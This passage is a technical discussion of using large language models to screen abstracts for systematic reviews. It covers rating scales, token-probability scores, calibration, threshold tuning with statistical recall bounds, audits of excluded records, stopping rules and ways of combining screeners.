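A five-point scale offers four thresholds at most, and some models use only part of the scale. FlanT5 in effect gave yes-or-no answers, rating 68.1% of the records 4 and 31.7% of them 2. Thresholds of 3 and 4 therefore select almost the same records, a threshold of 2 keeps nearly everything, and a threshold of 5 keeps almost nothing. OpenHermes-NeuralChat rated 47.2% of the records 3, so raising its threshold from 3 to 4 would remove nearly half of the records.

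A rating of 3 also meant different things in different reviews. In a review of dementia and heart disease, Mixtral rated all 19 relevant records 3 or higher and excluded 87.9% of the irrelevant ones. In a review of osteoarthritis, it rated only 24.0% of the relevant records 3 or higher.

Dennstädt and colleagues then tested different instructions on a new set of 521 records, 36 of them relevant. With the standard prompt, all four models found all 36, and their specificities ranged from 4.5% to 62.5%. Specificity fell in three of the four models when they were told to give a high score only if all or almost all criteria were met, although this instruction should have made them stricter. Mixtral's specificity fell from 62.5% to 56.3%.

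Switching from a 1-to-5 scale with a threshold of 3 to a 1-to-10 scale with a threshold of 6 raised specificity from 24.7% to 51.3% for Platypus 2 and from 12.6% to 50.5% for FlanT5, with no loss of recall for either. OpenHermes-NeuralChat missed one relevant record. Some of the improvement may come from the stricter cut-off rather than the finer scale, because the new threshold keeps the top five of ten ratings, while the old one kept the top three of five.

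### Ratings from 0 to 100

In theory, a 0-to-100 rating offers far more possible thresholds. In the most detailed test, Sciurti and colleagues had three small, cheap models screen the records of three finished reviews. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini through its paid service and ran Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B on their own computer.

| Review | Records | Passed at abstract stage | Finally included |
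|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine literacy | 1,757 | 64 | 18 |
| Antibiotic-resistant infections | 21,116 | 322 | 25 |
| Vitamins for COVID-19 | 7,693 | 72 | 37 |

The team listed inclusion criteria in the prompts but left out exclusion criteria to protect recall. The model could return a single token, the rating. Screening with GPT-4o mini cost between $0.14 and $1.93 per review, and its longest run took about 42 minutes. Gemma took over four hours on the same review but had no fees.

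The team set thresholds of 25, 50 and 75 in advance. It also tried a majority vote, which kept a record if at least two of the three models rated it at or above the threshold. The first two rows below use the human decisions at the abstract stage as the standard, and the last two use the final inclusions.

| | Threshold 25 | Threshold 50 | Threshold 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of single models, COVID-19 review | 87.5–93.1% | 87.5–93.1% | 73.6–91.7% |
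| Precision of single models, all reviews | Below 10% | At most 16% | At most 26% |
| Recall of the majority vote, all reviews | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Specificity of the majority vote, all reviews | 52.1–86.5% | 66.6–91.3% | 86.5–96.1% |

In the vaccine review, recall stayed above 90% at thresholds of 25 and 50, and a threshold of 75 brought specificity and the share of records correctly excluded above 80%. In the infections review, which was harder, GPT-4o mini had a recall of 74.5% and saved 89.0% of the reading at a threshold of 50, while Gemma had a recall of 89.8% and saved 78.7% at the same threshold. Precision works out at about 11% for GPT-4o mini and about 6% for Gemma. Llama kept nearly every record at all three thresholds.

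The majority vote did much better against the final inclusions. Since those were at most 1% of the records, the share of reading it saved was almost equal to its specificity. At a threshold of 75, it therefore removed at least 85% of the reading in every review without losing an included study. This is encouraging, but the three reviews had only 80 included studies in total, so the true loss could still be nearly 4%.

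Sciurti and colleagues also calculated, after the fact, which threshold came closest to both perfect recall and perfect specificity. The best value for Llama was 65, 97 or 55, depending on the review. For Gemma it was 75, 55 or 35. It varied less for GPT-4o mini, at about 48 in two reviews and 36 in the third. A rating of 60 from one of these models evidently doesn't mean the same thing in every review, and a threshold that worked in one may fail in the next. The calculation also weighs recall and specificity equally, which a team protecting recall wouldn't want.

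Finer scales do not prevent scores from bunching. *Towards LLM Accelerated Rapid Reviews for Software Tool Discovery* (2026) averaged inclusion probabilities from two models for 3,233 records. Of these, 569 scored above 0.90, about 400 scored between 0.25 and 0.90, and over 2,200 scored below 0.25. The team set its threshold at 0.90, where the curve of sorted scores began to drop, and measured a recall of 90.9% and a precision of 93.3% against human consensus. Scores below 0.25 are so close together that a small change in the threshold there could admit hundreds of records.

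### Reading the token probabilities

Instead of asking the model for a number, a team can use the probabilities from which the model produces its answer. The prompt asks a yes-or-no question, and the software records the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of the reply. The score is then the gap between them on a logarithmic scale, or the share belonging to "yes":

score = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

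Both versions put the records in the same order. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.08 and "no" 0.90, the score is about 0.08. The written answer would be "no", but a team with a threshold of 0.05 would keep the record. Such scores vary almost continuously, so few records tie and the team can choose among many thresholds. The same probabilities can refine a rating. If the model gives a probability of 0.4 to "3" and 0.6 to "4", the weighted rating is 3.6.

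The method needs those probabilities. Anyone running an open model can get them, but commercial services may return them for only a few of the most likely tokens, or not at all. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026) point out in *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* that most methods of measuring a model's uncertainty require access to its internal workings.

Even with access, the score can go wrong. The model may start its reply with some other word. It may also split the probability between "Yes" and "yes", so the software has to add up the probabilities of the variants. When a model writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model gives it. The probability is then close to 0 or 1, and the scores bunch at the two ends again.

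### Scoring each criterion separately

A reviewer can also prompt the model for the probability that a record meets each eligibility criterion. This requires criteria that the model can judge one at a time and a rule for combining the results. If the criteria were independent, the probability of meeting all of them would be the product of the separate probabilities. Another option is to use the lowest probability as the score. Either way, the reviewer can see which criterion lowered the score, which a single overall rating doesn't show.

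The product of the criterion scores shrinks quickly as criteria are added. Five criteria at 0.9 each give 0.59, but this does little harm to the ranking because every record in a review is scored on the same criteria. Missing information does more harm. Abstracts often leave out the setting or the exact outcome measured, and if the model scores a missing detail as a failed criterion, that one low value gives a relevant record a low overall score. The prompt therefore has to distinguish "not stated" from "not met".

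Turning each criterion into a yes-or-no question makes the problem worse, because requiring a record to pass every question can act as a strict threshold. OLIVER's prompt required a yes or no for every criterion, in a fixed order, and excluded the record if any answer went against it. If a model answered each of five such questions correctly for 95% of relevant records, and its errors were independent, only 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the relevant records would pass all five.

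### Confidence and calibration

OLIVER also asked for a number between 0 and 1 expressing the model's confidence in its decision. Anyone who wants to rank records by relevance has to subtract this number from 1 when the decision is "exclude" and leave it unchanged when the decision is "include". For example, a confidence of 0.95 in "exclude" means that the record is almost certainly irrelevant, so its relevance score should be 0.05.

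A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. Godhwani and Benrimoh used two measures of calibration. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The expected calibration error groups predictions by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

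They tested eight models on the psychosis review and on a review of mental-health monitoring through phones and wearable devices, which had 821 abstracts. Human reviewers sent 659 records from the psychosis review and 191 from the monitoring review to full-text reading. The results below are measured against those decisions.

| Model | Monitoring: recall | Brier | Calibration error | Psychosis: recall | Brier | Calibration error |
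|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 81% | 0.28 | 0.25 | 15% | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5-mini | 73% | 0.22 | 0.19 | 45% | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Gemini Flash | 73% | 0.35 | 0.28 | 7% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Claude Haiku | 68% | 0.48 | 0.45 | 14% | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 59% | 0.22 | 0.18 | 15% | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0.13 | 0.08 | 21% | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 55% | 0.37 | 0.51 | 26% | 0.59 | 0.68 |
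| Claude Sonnet | 31% | 0.16 | 0.05 | – | – | – |
| Grok 4 Fast, inclusive prompt | – | – | – | 62% | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Godhwani and Benrimoh conclude that models with high recall tended to be the worst calibrated. The table supports this only in part. Claude Sonnet had the lowest recall and the smallest calibration error in the monitoring review, and the inclusive prompt raised both Grok's recall and its error. But GPT-4o mini had the largest error in both reviews although its recall was not high, and GPT-5-mini had fairly high recall and a moderate error.

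Some connection is to be expected because, when relevant records are rare, a model that includes freely will be wrong about most of its inclusions. With the inclusive prompt, Grok passed 1,956 records, of which the human reviewers had passed 21%. If its stated confidence in those inclusions stayed near 90%, the gap between confidence and accuracy for that group would be about 70 points. A cautious model makes fewer of these errors, and most of its decisions are exclusions, which are nearly always right.

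However, part of the pattern may come from the scoring. Grok's decisions with that prompt were correct for 76% of the records, which is hard to reconcile with a Brier score of 0.66. Even if Grok had stated complete certainty in every wrong decision, its average confidence in the correct ones would have to be below 0.45 to produce that score. It seems more likely that the analysis treated Grok's stated confidence as a probability of relevance, so that a confident and correct exclusion counted as a large error.

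The calibration errors also change more between standards than the changed labels can explain. GPT-5's error in the psychosis review rose from 0.06 to 0.43 when the standard became the 71 finally included studies. This changed the labels of only 588 of the 7,741 records, which could move the usual calibration error by 0.08 at most. The published values are therefore weak evidence of how far to trust any particular model's confidence.

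Good calibration does not guarantee good recall either. Godhwani and Benrimoh also had a second model check the first and averaged their confidence scores. When GPT-5-nano checked Grok, this lowered the Brier score on the psychosis review to 0.08 or 0.09, but the pair found only 11% to 23% of the records that people had sent to full-text review, depending on how the pair settled disagreements.

### Why a badly calibrated score can still work

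When a team chooses a threshold from labelled records, the scores need to rank the records well but do not need to be true probabilities. Suppose a model rates every relevant record between 96 and 100 and every irrelevant one between 80 and 95. The irrelevant records' ratings are far too high as probabilities, but a threshold of 96 separates the two groups perfectly. Any change that preserves the order of the scores, such as halving or squaring them, changes the threshold but not which sets of records the team can choose to keep.

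Conversely, if 1% of the records in a search are relevant and a model gives every record a score of 0.01, the model is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.0099. But its scores don't help rank the records, because they are all the same.

Llama's ratings in the infections review come close to the first case. At a threshold of 75, the model excluded only about 13% of the irrelevant records. At 97, Sciurti and colleagues found that it excluded at least 70% of them and kept more than 80% of the relevant ones. The ratings had bunched near the top of the scale, but differences within the bunch still helped separate relevant from irrelevant records, which the three thresholds fixed in advance had not shown.

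Poor calibration does matter when a team applies the cost rule, which needs real probabilities, or reuses a threshold from an earlier review without checking it. No choice of threshold can correct a score that ranks records in the wrong order, for example when records rated 60 are relevant more often than records rated 80. Nor can a threshold separate records that have the same score.

### Adding a signal from another classifier

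If an LLM's own confidence is unreliable, a separate classifier might identify the doubtful records. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha tested this on eight drug reviews from the 2006 collection that popularized the 95% recall target. They trained the classifier on labelled records, using each record's text and its links to similar papers. The classifier marked a record "maybe" when the probabilities it gave for inclusion and exclusion differed by less than 0.15. GPT-5.4-mini then screened the records with or without the classifier's output in its prompt.

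The gains were small. Giving the model the classifier's full output for every record raised average recall from 91% with the plain prompt to 92%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The share of reading saved at 95% recall, beyond what random discarding would save, rose from 47% to 52%, but the prompts used 28% more tokens. Giving the output only for "maybe" records also produced 92% average recall and used 5% more tokens, but it did not improve significantly on the plain prompt by any measure.

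The "maybe" label would not work well for choosing records for people to check. It covered 14.5% of all records but only 21.1% of the relevant ones. A looser rule caught 53.1% of the relevant records but marked 42.2% of all records. The classifier also needs labelled records to learn from, which a new review doesn't have at the start.

In another version, the LLM rechecked any record where it had reported less than high confidence or used words such as "unclear". This happened for 22.2% of the records, and no decisions changed. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha take this as decisive evidence that LLMs can't identify and correct their own doubtful decisions, but the token counts give reason to doubt the result. A second, longer prompt for over a fifth of the records should have raised token use noticeably, yet this version used 323 tokens per record, compared with 324 for the plain prompt. Either the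 count left out the second calls or some never reached the model.

Their ranking result, an AUC of about 0.53, also needs careful interpretation. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant record scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so 0.5 is chance. To calculate it, they converted high, medium and low confidence to 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1, apparently ignoring whether the model had decided to include or exclude the record. A confident exclusion would then rank as high as a confident inclusion, and the AUC would be near chance however good the decisions were. Reversing the scores of the excluded records would give six levels, from confident exclusion to confident inclusion, and a team could use that ranking to set a threshold.

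## Setting the threshold and checking what it excludes

Once a team has a recall target and a score for every record, it has to find the cut-off that meets the target. Threshold tuning means choosing that cut-off from records whose correct labels the team already knows. It takes seven steps:

1. Fix the recall target, and how confident the team wants to be of meeting it, before anyone sees a score.
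2. Draw a random sample of the search results and have people label each record as relevant or irrelevant.
3. Score the sample with the same model, prompt and settings that will screen the rest.
4. Find the highest threshold at which the sample meets the target.
5. Test that threshold on a second random sample with fresh labels.
6. Apply it to the remaining records.
7. Read a random sample of the excluded records to see what the model missed.

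Suppose a team does this for the running example, a search that returned 10,000 records, 1% of them relevant. The team wants 95% recall. It labels 2,000 records and finds 20 relevant ones, which the model has scored as follows on a scale from 0 to 100:

97, 96, 95, 93, 92, 90, 88, 87, 85, 84, 82, 80, 76, 71, 64, 58, 52, 43, 26, 8

To reach 95%, the threshold has to keep 19 of the 20, so it can be no higher than 26.

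| Threshold | Relevant records kept (of 20) | Recall in the sample | Irrelevant records kept (of 1,980) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 14 | 70% | 26 | 98.7% |
| 43 | 18 | 90% | 82 | 95.9% |
| 26 | 19 | 95% | 198 | 90.0% |
| 8 | 20 | 100% | 990 | 50.0% |

A threshold of 26 would keep about 1,085 records from the whole search. Catching the last relevant record in the sample would require a threshold that keeps about half of all the records. Because one label can change the number of records kept this much, it is worth having two people label the sample independently, without seeing the scores.

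The sample has to be random. Labelling the model's highest-scoring records would find relevant ones faster, but would miss the relevant records with low scores, which determine the threshold.

A team with a fixed recall target needs the scores of known relevant records to set its threshold. Irrelevant records affect its workload but not the threshold. *TiAb Review Plugin* gives users a slider that previews how many records each threshold would include, on the grounds that the best threshold depends on prevalence. That is true for a team weighing recall against workload, but a team with a fixed target can't choose a threshold from the number of inclusions alone.

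### How many relevant records the sample needs

A threshold that keeps 95% of the relevant records in the sample will, on average, keep less than 95% of those in the whole search. The scores of the sample's 20 relevant records divide the search's relevant records into 21 groups of equal size on average: those above the highest score, those between each pair of neighbouring scores, and those below the lowest. A threshold at the 19th-highest score keeps 19 of the 21 groups, or an average of 90.5% of the relevant records. In general, a threshold at the jth-highest of n relevant scores has an average recall of about j / (n + 1).

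*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes this bias in software that helps lawyers find relevant documents. The lawyers read a ranked list from the top and stop at some point. A threshold on a fixed set of scores also sets a stopping point in a ranked list, so the same arithmetic applies.

Conformal risk control, a general method for limiting a model's average error, corrects the bias by counting one extra miss. *CARE* (2026), a paper on medical summaries, sets out the theorem. Applied to recall, it requires that

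(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the share of relevant records the team is willing to lose

With 20 relevant records and one miss, the left side is 2/21, or 9.5%, which is above the 5% that a 95% target allows. The team would have to lower the threshold to 8 so that there are no misses and the left side falls to 1/21, or 4.8%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses the same approach to set a minimum recall for a detector of false answers from LLMs, tuning the threshold on positive cases only.

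The conformal guarantee holds on average over many samples, so a particular team's threshold may still fall short. A team that wants assurance about its own threshold needs a confidence bound. A screener with true recall r keeps all n relevant records in a random sample with probability rⁿ. If it does keep them all, values of r that make this probability less than 5% are implausible, so the one-sided 95% lower bound on recall is 0.05^(1/n). This bound is 69% for n = 8 and 86% for n = 20. Reaching 95% takes 59 relevant records, and reaching 99% takes 299.

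A larger sample can include a few misses and still meet the target:

| Relevant records missed in the sample | Relevant records needed for an average recall of 95% | Relevant records needed for 95% confidence of at least 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 59 |
| 1 | 39 | 93 |
| 2 | 59 | 124 |

The last column follows from a rule that Lewis, Yang and Frieder propose. The team decides how many relevant records to collect, looks up how many of the highest-scoring ones the threshold has to keep, and sets the threshold at the lowest score among them. An older rule from legal work collects 10 relevant records and keeps them all, for 70% recall with 95% confidence. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) extends the proof of the older rule to other targets. Lewis and colleagues show that 9 records would have been enough for the 70% target.

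Sample sizes between the steps are wasteful. A team with 92 relevant records still has to keep all of them, though with 93 it could miss one. It would do more labelling than a team with 59, and it would also pass more irrelevant records, because the lowest of 92 scores will usually be lower than the lowest of 59.

If a team fixed the rule and the screener in advance, the bound already accounts for choosing the threshold on the same sample, so the team could skip the second sample. A team that tries several prompts or models and keeps the best one needs fresh labels, because that one may have performed best on the first set by chance.

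At a prevalence of 1%, finding 59 relevant records means labelling about 5,900, more than half of the records in the running example's search. A team that can't label that many has to accept a lower target or less confidence.

### Five models and eight relevant records

*Validating Large Language Models for Title-Abstract Screening in Low-Prevalence Systematic Reviews* (May 2026) shows how little a small sample can establish. Researchers at the Norwegian Institute for Water Research randomly sampled 500 of the 1,801 records in a finished review of urban green space and mental health. The human reviewers had passed eight of the 500. Five models, now rather old, screened the sample with a prompt that instructed them to be lenient.

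| Model | Relevant records kept (of 8) | Recall | 95% interval | Irrelevant records kept (of 492) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8 | 100% | 67.6–100% | 70 |
| Mistral Large | 8 | 100% | 67.6–100% | 149 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7 | 87.5% | 52.9–97.8% | 61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 87.5% | 52.9–97.8% | 61 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3 | 37.5% | 13.7–69.4% | 10 |

The study places Gemini and Mistral above the usual 95% recall requirement and the other three below it. Only the verdict on DeepSeek is secure, since even the top of its interval is far below 95%. A model with a true recall of 80% would keep all eight records 17% of the time, while a model with a true recall of 95% would miss at least one 34% of the time. (The lower limit of 67.6% differs slightly from the 69% above because the study used a two-sided interval and another formula.)

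GPT-4.1's only miss also depends on a doubtful label. The human reviewers had been unsure about the study, which was from Dhaka in Bangladesh, and later excluded it after reading the full text, so GPT-4.1 would have missed nothing if judged against the final decisions. The paper says that Claude made the same decisions as GPT-4.1, but attributes Claude's one miss to its classing Serbia as a high-income country, so apparently only the totals match.

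The researchers also refined their prompt using the models' output on these same 500 records, and they acknowledge that this may have made the results slightly optimistic.

Finding 59 relevant records at this prevalence would mean labelling about 3,700 records, twice as many as the review had. For a review this small, sampling can't give much assurance that recall meets a strict target. Labelling all 1,801 records would give the models' exact recall on this review but leave nothing for a model to screen.

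### Auditing the excluded records

To audit the screener, the team checks its exclusions for relevant records. In the running example, the screener kept 95 relevant records and excluded 8,915 records in total. Suppose the team reads a random sample of 300 exclusions and finds none relevant.

Finding no relevant records in a sample of 300 exclusions is weak evidence that recall is high. If a share q of the exclusions is relevant, the chance of finding none in 300 is (1 − q)³⁰⁰, which stays above 5% until q reaches about 0.99%. That share of the 8,915 excluded records is about 88. With 95 relevant records found, recall could therefore be as low as 95 / (95 + 88), or 52%.

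A quick approximation is that when n checks find nothing, the true rate could be as high as 3/n. The problem is familiar in medicine, and *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) cites a 1983 paper on it with the apt title *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*

In the running example, only 5 of the excluded abstracts are relevant, so an audit of 300 would find none of them 84% of the time. If the screener had missed 50, the same audit would still find none about 18% of the time. To rule out a recall below 95%, the team would have to read about 3,500 excluded abstracts without finding a relevant one.

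Reading the records just below the threshold is a better way to recover missed studies than reading a random sample of exclusions. In the score bands used earlier for this search, the 600 records just below the threshold contained 2 of the 5 missed studies, while a random 600 exclusions would contain 0.3 on average. But this check can't replace a random audit, because it doesn't measure how many relevant records have lower scores.

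In an audit reported in *SciLitBench* (2026), a benchmark for LLM-assisted literature reviews, researchers labelled 2,000 records, of which 52 were relevant, and used 1,800 of the 2,000 to compare models and voting rules. They chose the most precise combination that missed no relevant records in that set. Even if the set had contained all 52 relevant records, finding every one would put the lower bound on recall at only 94%. The actual assurance was weaker because the researchers chose the combination from many candidates using the same records.

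They then applied the winning combination to 40,981 new records, and it excluded 36,816. In a random sample of 500 exclusions, they found 2 relevant records. At that rate, the screener missed about 147 in total. The new records yielded 1,767 inclusions, so if those are all correct, recall was about 92%. The one-sided 95% upper limit is about 460 missed records, which would lower recall to 79%. The audit was worth doing because it found misses despite the perfect test score.

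When an audit fails, teams naturally tend to lower the threshold and audit again until the result is clean. Lewis and colleagues point out that this favours stopping on a lucky sample. If an inadequate screener has a 5% chance of passing any one audit, it has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. A team that expects to repeat its audit should plan the number of attempts and make each test stricter.

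### The dispute over binomial intervals

The bounds above use the binomial distribution. Madeyski and colleagues advise against this because it assumes that the items are independent and identically distributed, which they consider unlikely for a set of abstracts. They reject bootstrapping, which resamples the labelled records with replacement, for the same reason. Instead, they suggest drawing many subsamples from the labelled sample without replacement and using the spread of the results.

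The similarity between abstracts from one search doesn't invalidate the calculation. Once the model has screened the search, every relevant record is either kept or missed, and chance affects only which records the team draws. If the team draws them at random, the number of misses in the sample follows a known distribution.

Strictly, that distribution is hypergeometric because no record is drawn twice. The binomial slightly overstates the uncertainty. Lewis and colleagues show that this is conservative for any recall target above 50%. In the audit of 300 exclusions, the exact calculation allows for 87 missed records instead of 88.

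The difference grows when the sample covers much of the search. If the team knew that the search contained 100 relevant records, it would need to see only 39 of them, all kept, to rule out a recall below 95%. If it doesn't know the total, it needs to see 59 to be safe.

Resampling does worse when the model misses no relevant records, which is the case that matters most. Gemini kept all eight relevant records in the five-model study, so every subsample containing any of them would also show 100% recall, and the interval would run from 100% to 100%. Bootstrapping has the same flaw. When there are some misses, the width of the subsampling interval depends on the size of the subsamples, and it shrinks toward zero as they approach the full sample and become nearly identical.

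Madeyski and colleagues illustrate their method with simulated samples of 100 to 500 records, based on two models whose results on about 4,500 records were already known. Such a simulation shows how much samples vary, but a team tuning a threshold has only its sample, not the full results.

Madeyski and colleagues' objection is sound when the sample isn't a simple random one. If a team sampled whole trials but counted each trial's reports separately, a binomial interval would be too narrow, because reports of the same trial would tend to be kept or missed together. The interval would also be too narrow if the team used records from a few past reviews to make a claim about future ones. They are also right that there is no sampling error once a team has labelled every record in a review.

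### Ranking the records and stopping by rule

A team can also have people read the records in order of predicted relevance until a stopping rule is met, rather than fixing a cut-off before anyone reads anything. Every record they read adds evidence about how many relevant ones are left. Most research on this approach concerns active-learning tools, but LLM scores can also be used to rank the records.

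Two popular stopping rules are unreliable. Under one, reviewers estimate the total number of relevant records from a sample and stop when they have found that many. *When to stop reviewing* gives the example of 5 relevant records in a sample of 100, which suggests 500 in a search of 10,000. The 95% interval around that estimate runs from about 160 to 1,130. If the estimate is too low, reviewers stop too early, and if it is too high, they may read every record without reaching it. Under the other rule, reviewers stop after a set number of irrelevant records in a row.

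Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, propose a test instead. Reviewers stop reading in ranked order and draw unread records at random. After each one, they calculate how likely it would be to find so few relevant records if recall were still below the target. They stop when that probability drops below 5%. A second version treats the most recently read records as though they were a random sample. The researchers simulated these rules 100 times on each of 21 datasets, with a target of 95%:

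| Stopping rule | Average work saved | Runs that missed the target |
|---|---|---|
| Test on a random sample of unread records | 15% | 3.3% |
| Test on recently read records | 17% | 1.0% |
| 50 irrelevant records in a row | 41% | 39% |
| Estimated total reached | Most often none | 39.7% |

The reliable rules save little work because reviewers have to read many records to rule out a handful of missed ones. One dataset had 47 relevant records among 5,999. The software had found 45 of them with 5,029 records still unread, but reviewers then had to show that fewer than 3 of those were relevant. A better ranking wouldn't remove this burden because it comes from the small number of relevant records, which is also why audits are so large.

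One clear advantage of the test over an untested cut-off is that if the model ranks badly, reviewers read more abstracts instead of losing studies. Ranking suits a team that plans to have people read the likely inclusions anyway. A fixed cut-off makes more sense when the model's decisions will replace abstract reading altogether, or when a series of updates will use the same screener.

The conference abstract *Every record or rank and stop* (November 2026) argues for having an LLM decide on every record. Its screener kept 191 of 202 relevant records (94.6%) across 38 topics, and the abstract claims that this approach avoids the risk of leaving a tail of records unscreened. The model does read every record, but people still don't read the ones it excludes, so those need an audit just as much as an unread tail does.

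Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, question the recall target itself. They trace it to lawsuits, where one side may have to show that it has handed over an agreed share of the relevant documents. A review, they argue, should stop when more reading is unlikely to change the decision it informs. Under their rule, reviewers continue only if

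chance that the next record bears on the decision × value of knowing the right answer > cost of reading the record

If the chance is 1% and the right answer is worth £200, the next record is worth at most £2. In tests, this approach generally balanced costs and benefits better than recall-based rules, under the assumed costs and payoffs. A companion paper, *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, also from 2026, describes methods that stop when the evidence seems sufficient. They cut the reading substantially and kept the same conclusion in most of the diagnostic test reviews examined.

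An assurance that holds only for "most" cases is weak for a medical review. The method also requires one well-defined decision, such as whether a test is accurate enough to adopt, but many reviews serve readers who face different decisions.

Published reviews often give no stopping rule. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, a 2025 survey, found 96 reviews in which software had excluded records automatically, and 57 of them didn't report when the automatic exclusion began. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*, a 2024 commentary, recommends stating a recall target and how confident the team is of having reached it. The first step of the procedure above sets both numbers.

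### Borrowing a threshold from other reviews

Since labels are so expensive, it is tempting to take them from reviews that have already finished. Wang, Scells and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Generative Large Language Models for Systematic Review Screening Automation*, tested this on a large scale. (They are not the team that studied human error rates.) They asked each model whether a study belonged in a review, giving it the review's title but not the eligibility criteria, and scored the record as

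score = P(yes) − P(no)

They then rescaled the scores within each review so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. The published formula sets negative differences to 0, which would give all the records that the model rejected the same lowest score. The results make sense only if the experiments kept the negative values, so anyone copying the method should keep them too.

To set the cut-off for a review, they used the human decisions from every other review in the same test collection to find the score that reached the target recall in each, then took the median of those scores. They call this calibration, but it is threshold tuning as the term is used here. The table gives the results for their best single model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. "Met" is the share of reviews in which the model reached 95% recall, and "excluded" is the average share of records it removed.

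| Collection | Plain yes or no: met | Excluded | Cut-off for 95%: met | Excluded | Cut-off for 100%: met | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEF 2017 | 26% | 56% | 52% | 44% | 96% | 20% |
| CLEF 2018 | 27% | 59% | 50% | 46% | 100% | 24% |
| CLEF 2019, diagnostic tests | 62% | 49% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 34% |
| CLEF 2019, treatments | 42% | 48% | 50% | 42% | 65% | 34% |
| Seed Collection | 54% | 40% | 51% | 41% | 56% | 38% |

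With the 95% cut-off, only about half the reviews met the recall target, although Wang and colleagues conclude that the tuned models "reliably meet their pre-set recall targets". For every model they tuned this way, the share was between 47% and 57% in every collection. This is probably because they used a median cut-off, which is low enough for about half the reviews and too high for the rest.

Tuning the cut-off still made a large difference to models with poor default recall. On the 2017 collection, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had an average recall of only 41% when it answered yes or no. With the cut-off tuned for 95% recall, it reached 93%, although the share of records excluded fell from 91% to 25%. An ensemble of both Llama models and an older classifier reached the same recall while excluding half the records.

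Wang and colleagues also tried using seed studies, the examples that reviewers often know before they search, to set the cut-off. If a seed study scored below the default cut-off, they lowered the cut-off to its score. This was possible only in the Seed Collection, where it raised the smaller Llama model's average recall from 90% to 97% and the share of reviews that met the target from 54% to 77%. The model then excluded 22% of the records instead of 40%. Seed studies take little effort to collect and come from the review being screened, but they are not a random sample and may be easier to recognise than the studies the search is meant to find.

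Later work again uses labels from the review itself. *Calibrating Large Language Model Probabilities to Achieve Target Recall in Systematic Review*, a 2025 conference abstract, divided the records of one finished review into three parts. It used 20% to turn the model's token probabilities into better estimates of relevance, another 20% to choose the threshold, and the remaining 60% to test it. This follows the procedure above, but in a live review people would have to label 40% of the records before the model excluded any.

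A borrowed threshold fails when relevant records score lower in the new review than in the old ones. This may happen because the new criteria depend on details that abstracts leave out, or because the reviewers passed more borderline records. The same change in threshold had different effects in Madeyski and colleagues' two software-engineering reviews, where ChatGPT-4 rated records on a short scale. Lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 recovered 15 of the 148 relevant records in one review, raising recall from 76% to 86%, but only 2 of 64 in the other, raising recall from 75% to 78%.

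Rescaling each review's scores from 0 to 1 doesn't solve the problem, because the scale depends on that review's highest and lowest scores. Suppose the raw scores in one review run from −0.9 to 0.8. A rescaled cut-off of 0.4 corresponds to a raw score of −0.22. If the scores in another review run from −0.9 to 0.3, the same cut-off corresponds to −0.42. A record with a raw score of −0.3 would pass in the second review and fail in the first.

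A team that has to borrow a threshold from earlier reviews can use the lowest one instead of the median. If the new review is like a random draw from the same pool as the earlier ones, the chance that it needs a lower threshold than all n of them is at most 1 / (n + 1). Taking the lowest threshold from 19 earlier reviews would give at least a 95% chance of meeting the recall target, but it would let through many more irrelevant records than the median would. This calculation depends on the number of reviews, so thousands of labeled records from two or three reviews don't help much. It also fails if the new review differs in kind from the earlier ones, for example if they all concerned drug trials and the new one covers qualitative research.

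## Combining models and people to change the trade-off

Changing a threshold trades one model's recall against its specificity. A second screener, either another model or a person, can improve this trade-off because it may keep relevant records that the first one missed. How much it helps depends on how the team combines the screeners' decisions and how often both miss the same records.

### Three rules for combining decisions

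A team can keep a record if any screener keeps it, if most do, or only if all do. Papers often call the "any" rule a union or parallel combination. They call the "all" rule a series combination, because it has the same effect as giving each screener only the records the previous one kept.

Suppose two screeners have recalls r₁ and r₂ and specificities s₁ and s₂, and their errors are independent, so that one screener's mistake on a record makes the other's no more or less likely. Under the "any" rule, the pair loses a relevant record only when both miss it, and excludes an irrelevant record only when both exclude it:

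recall = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂), specificity = s₁ × s₂

Under the "all" rule, the two formulas change places:

recall = r₁ × r₂, specificity = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)

The table applies the rules to a search with 100 relevant records among 10,000, using screeners that each have 90% recall and 95% specificity.

| Rule | Recall | Specificity | Relevant records kept | Irrelevant records kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
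| One screener alone | 90% | 95% | 90 | 495 |
| Either of two | 99% | 90.25% | 99 | 965 |
| Both of two | 81% | 99.75% | 81 | 25 |
| At least two of three | 97.2% | 99.3% | 97 | 72 |

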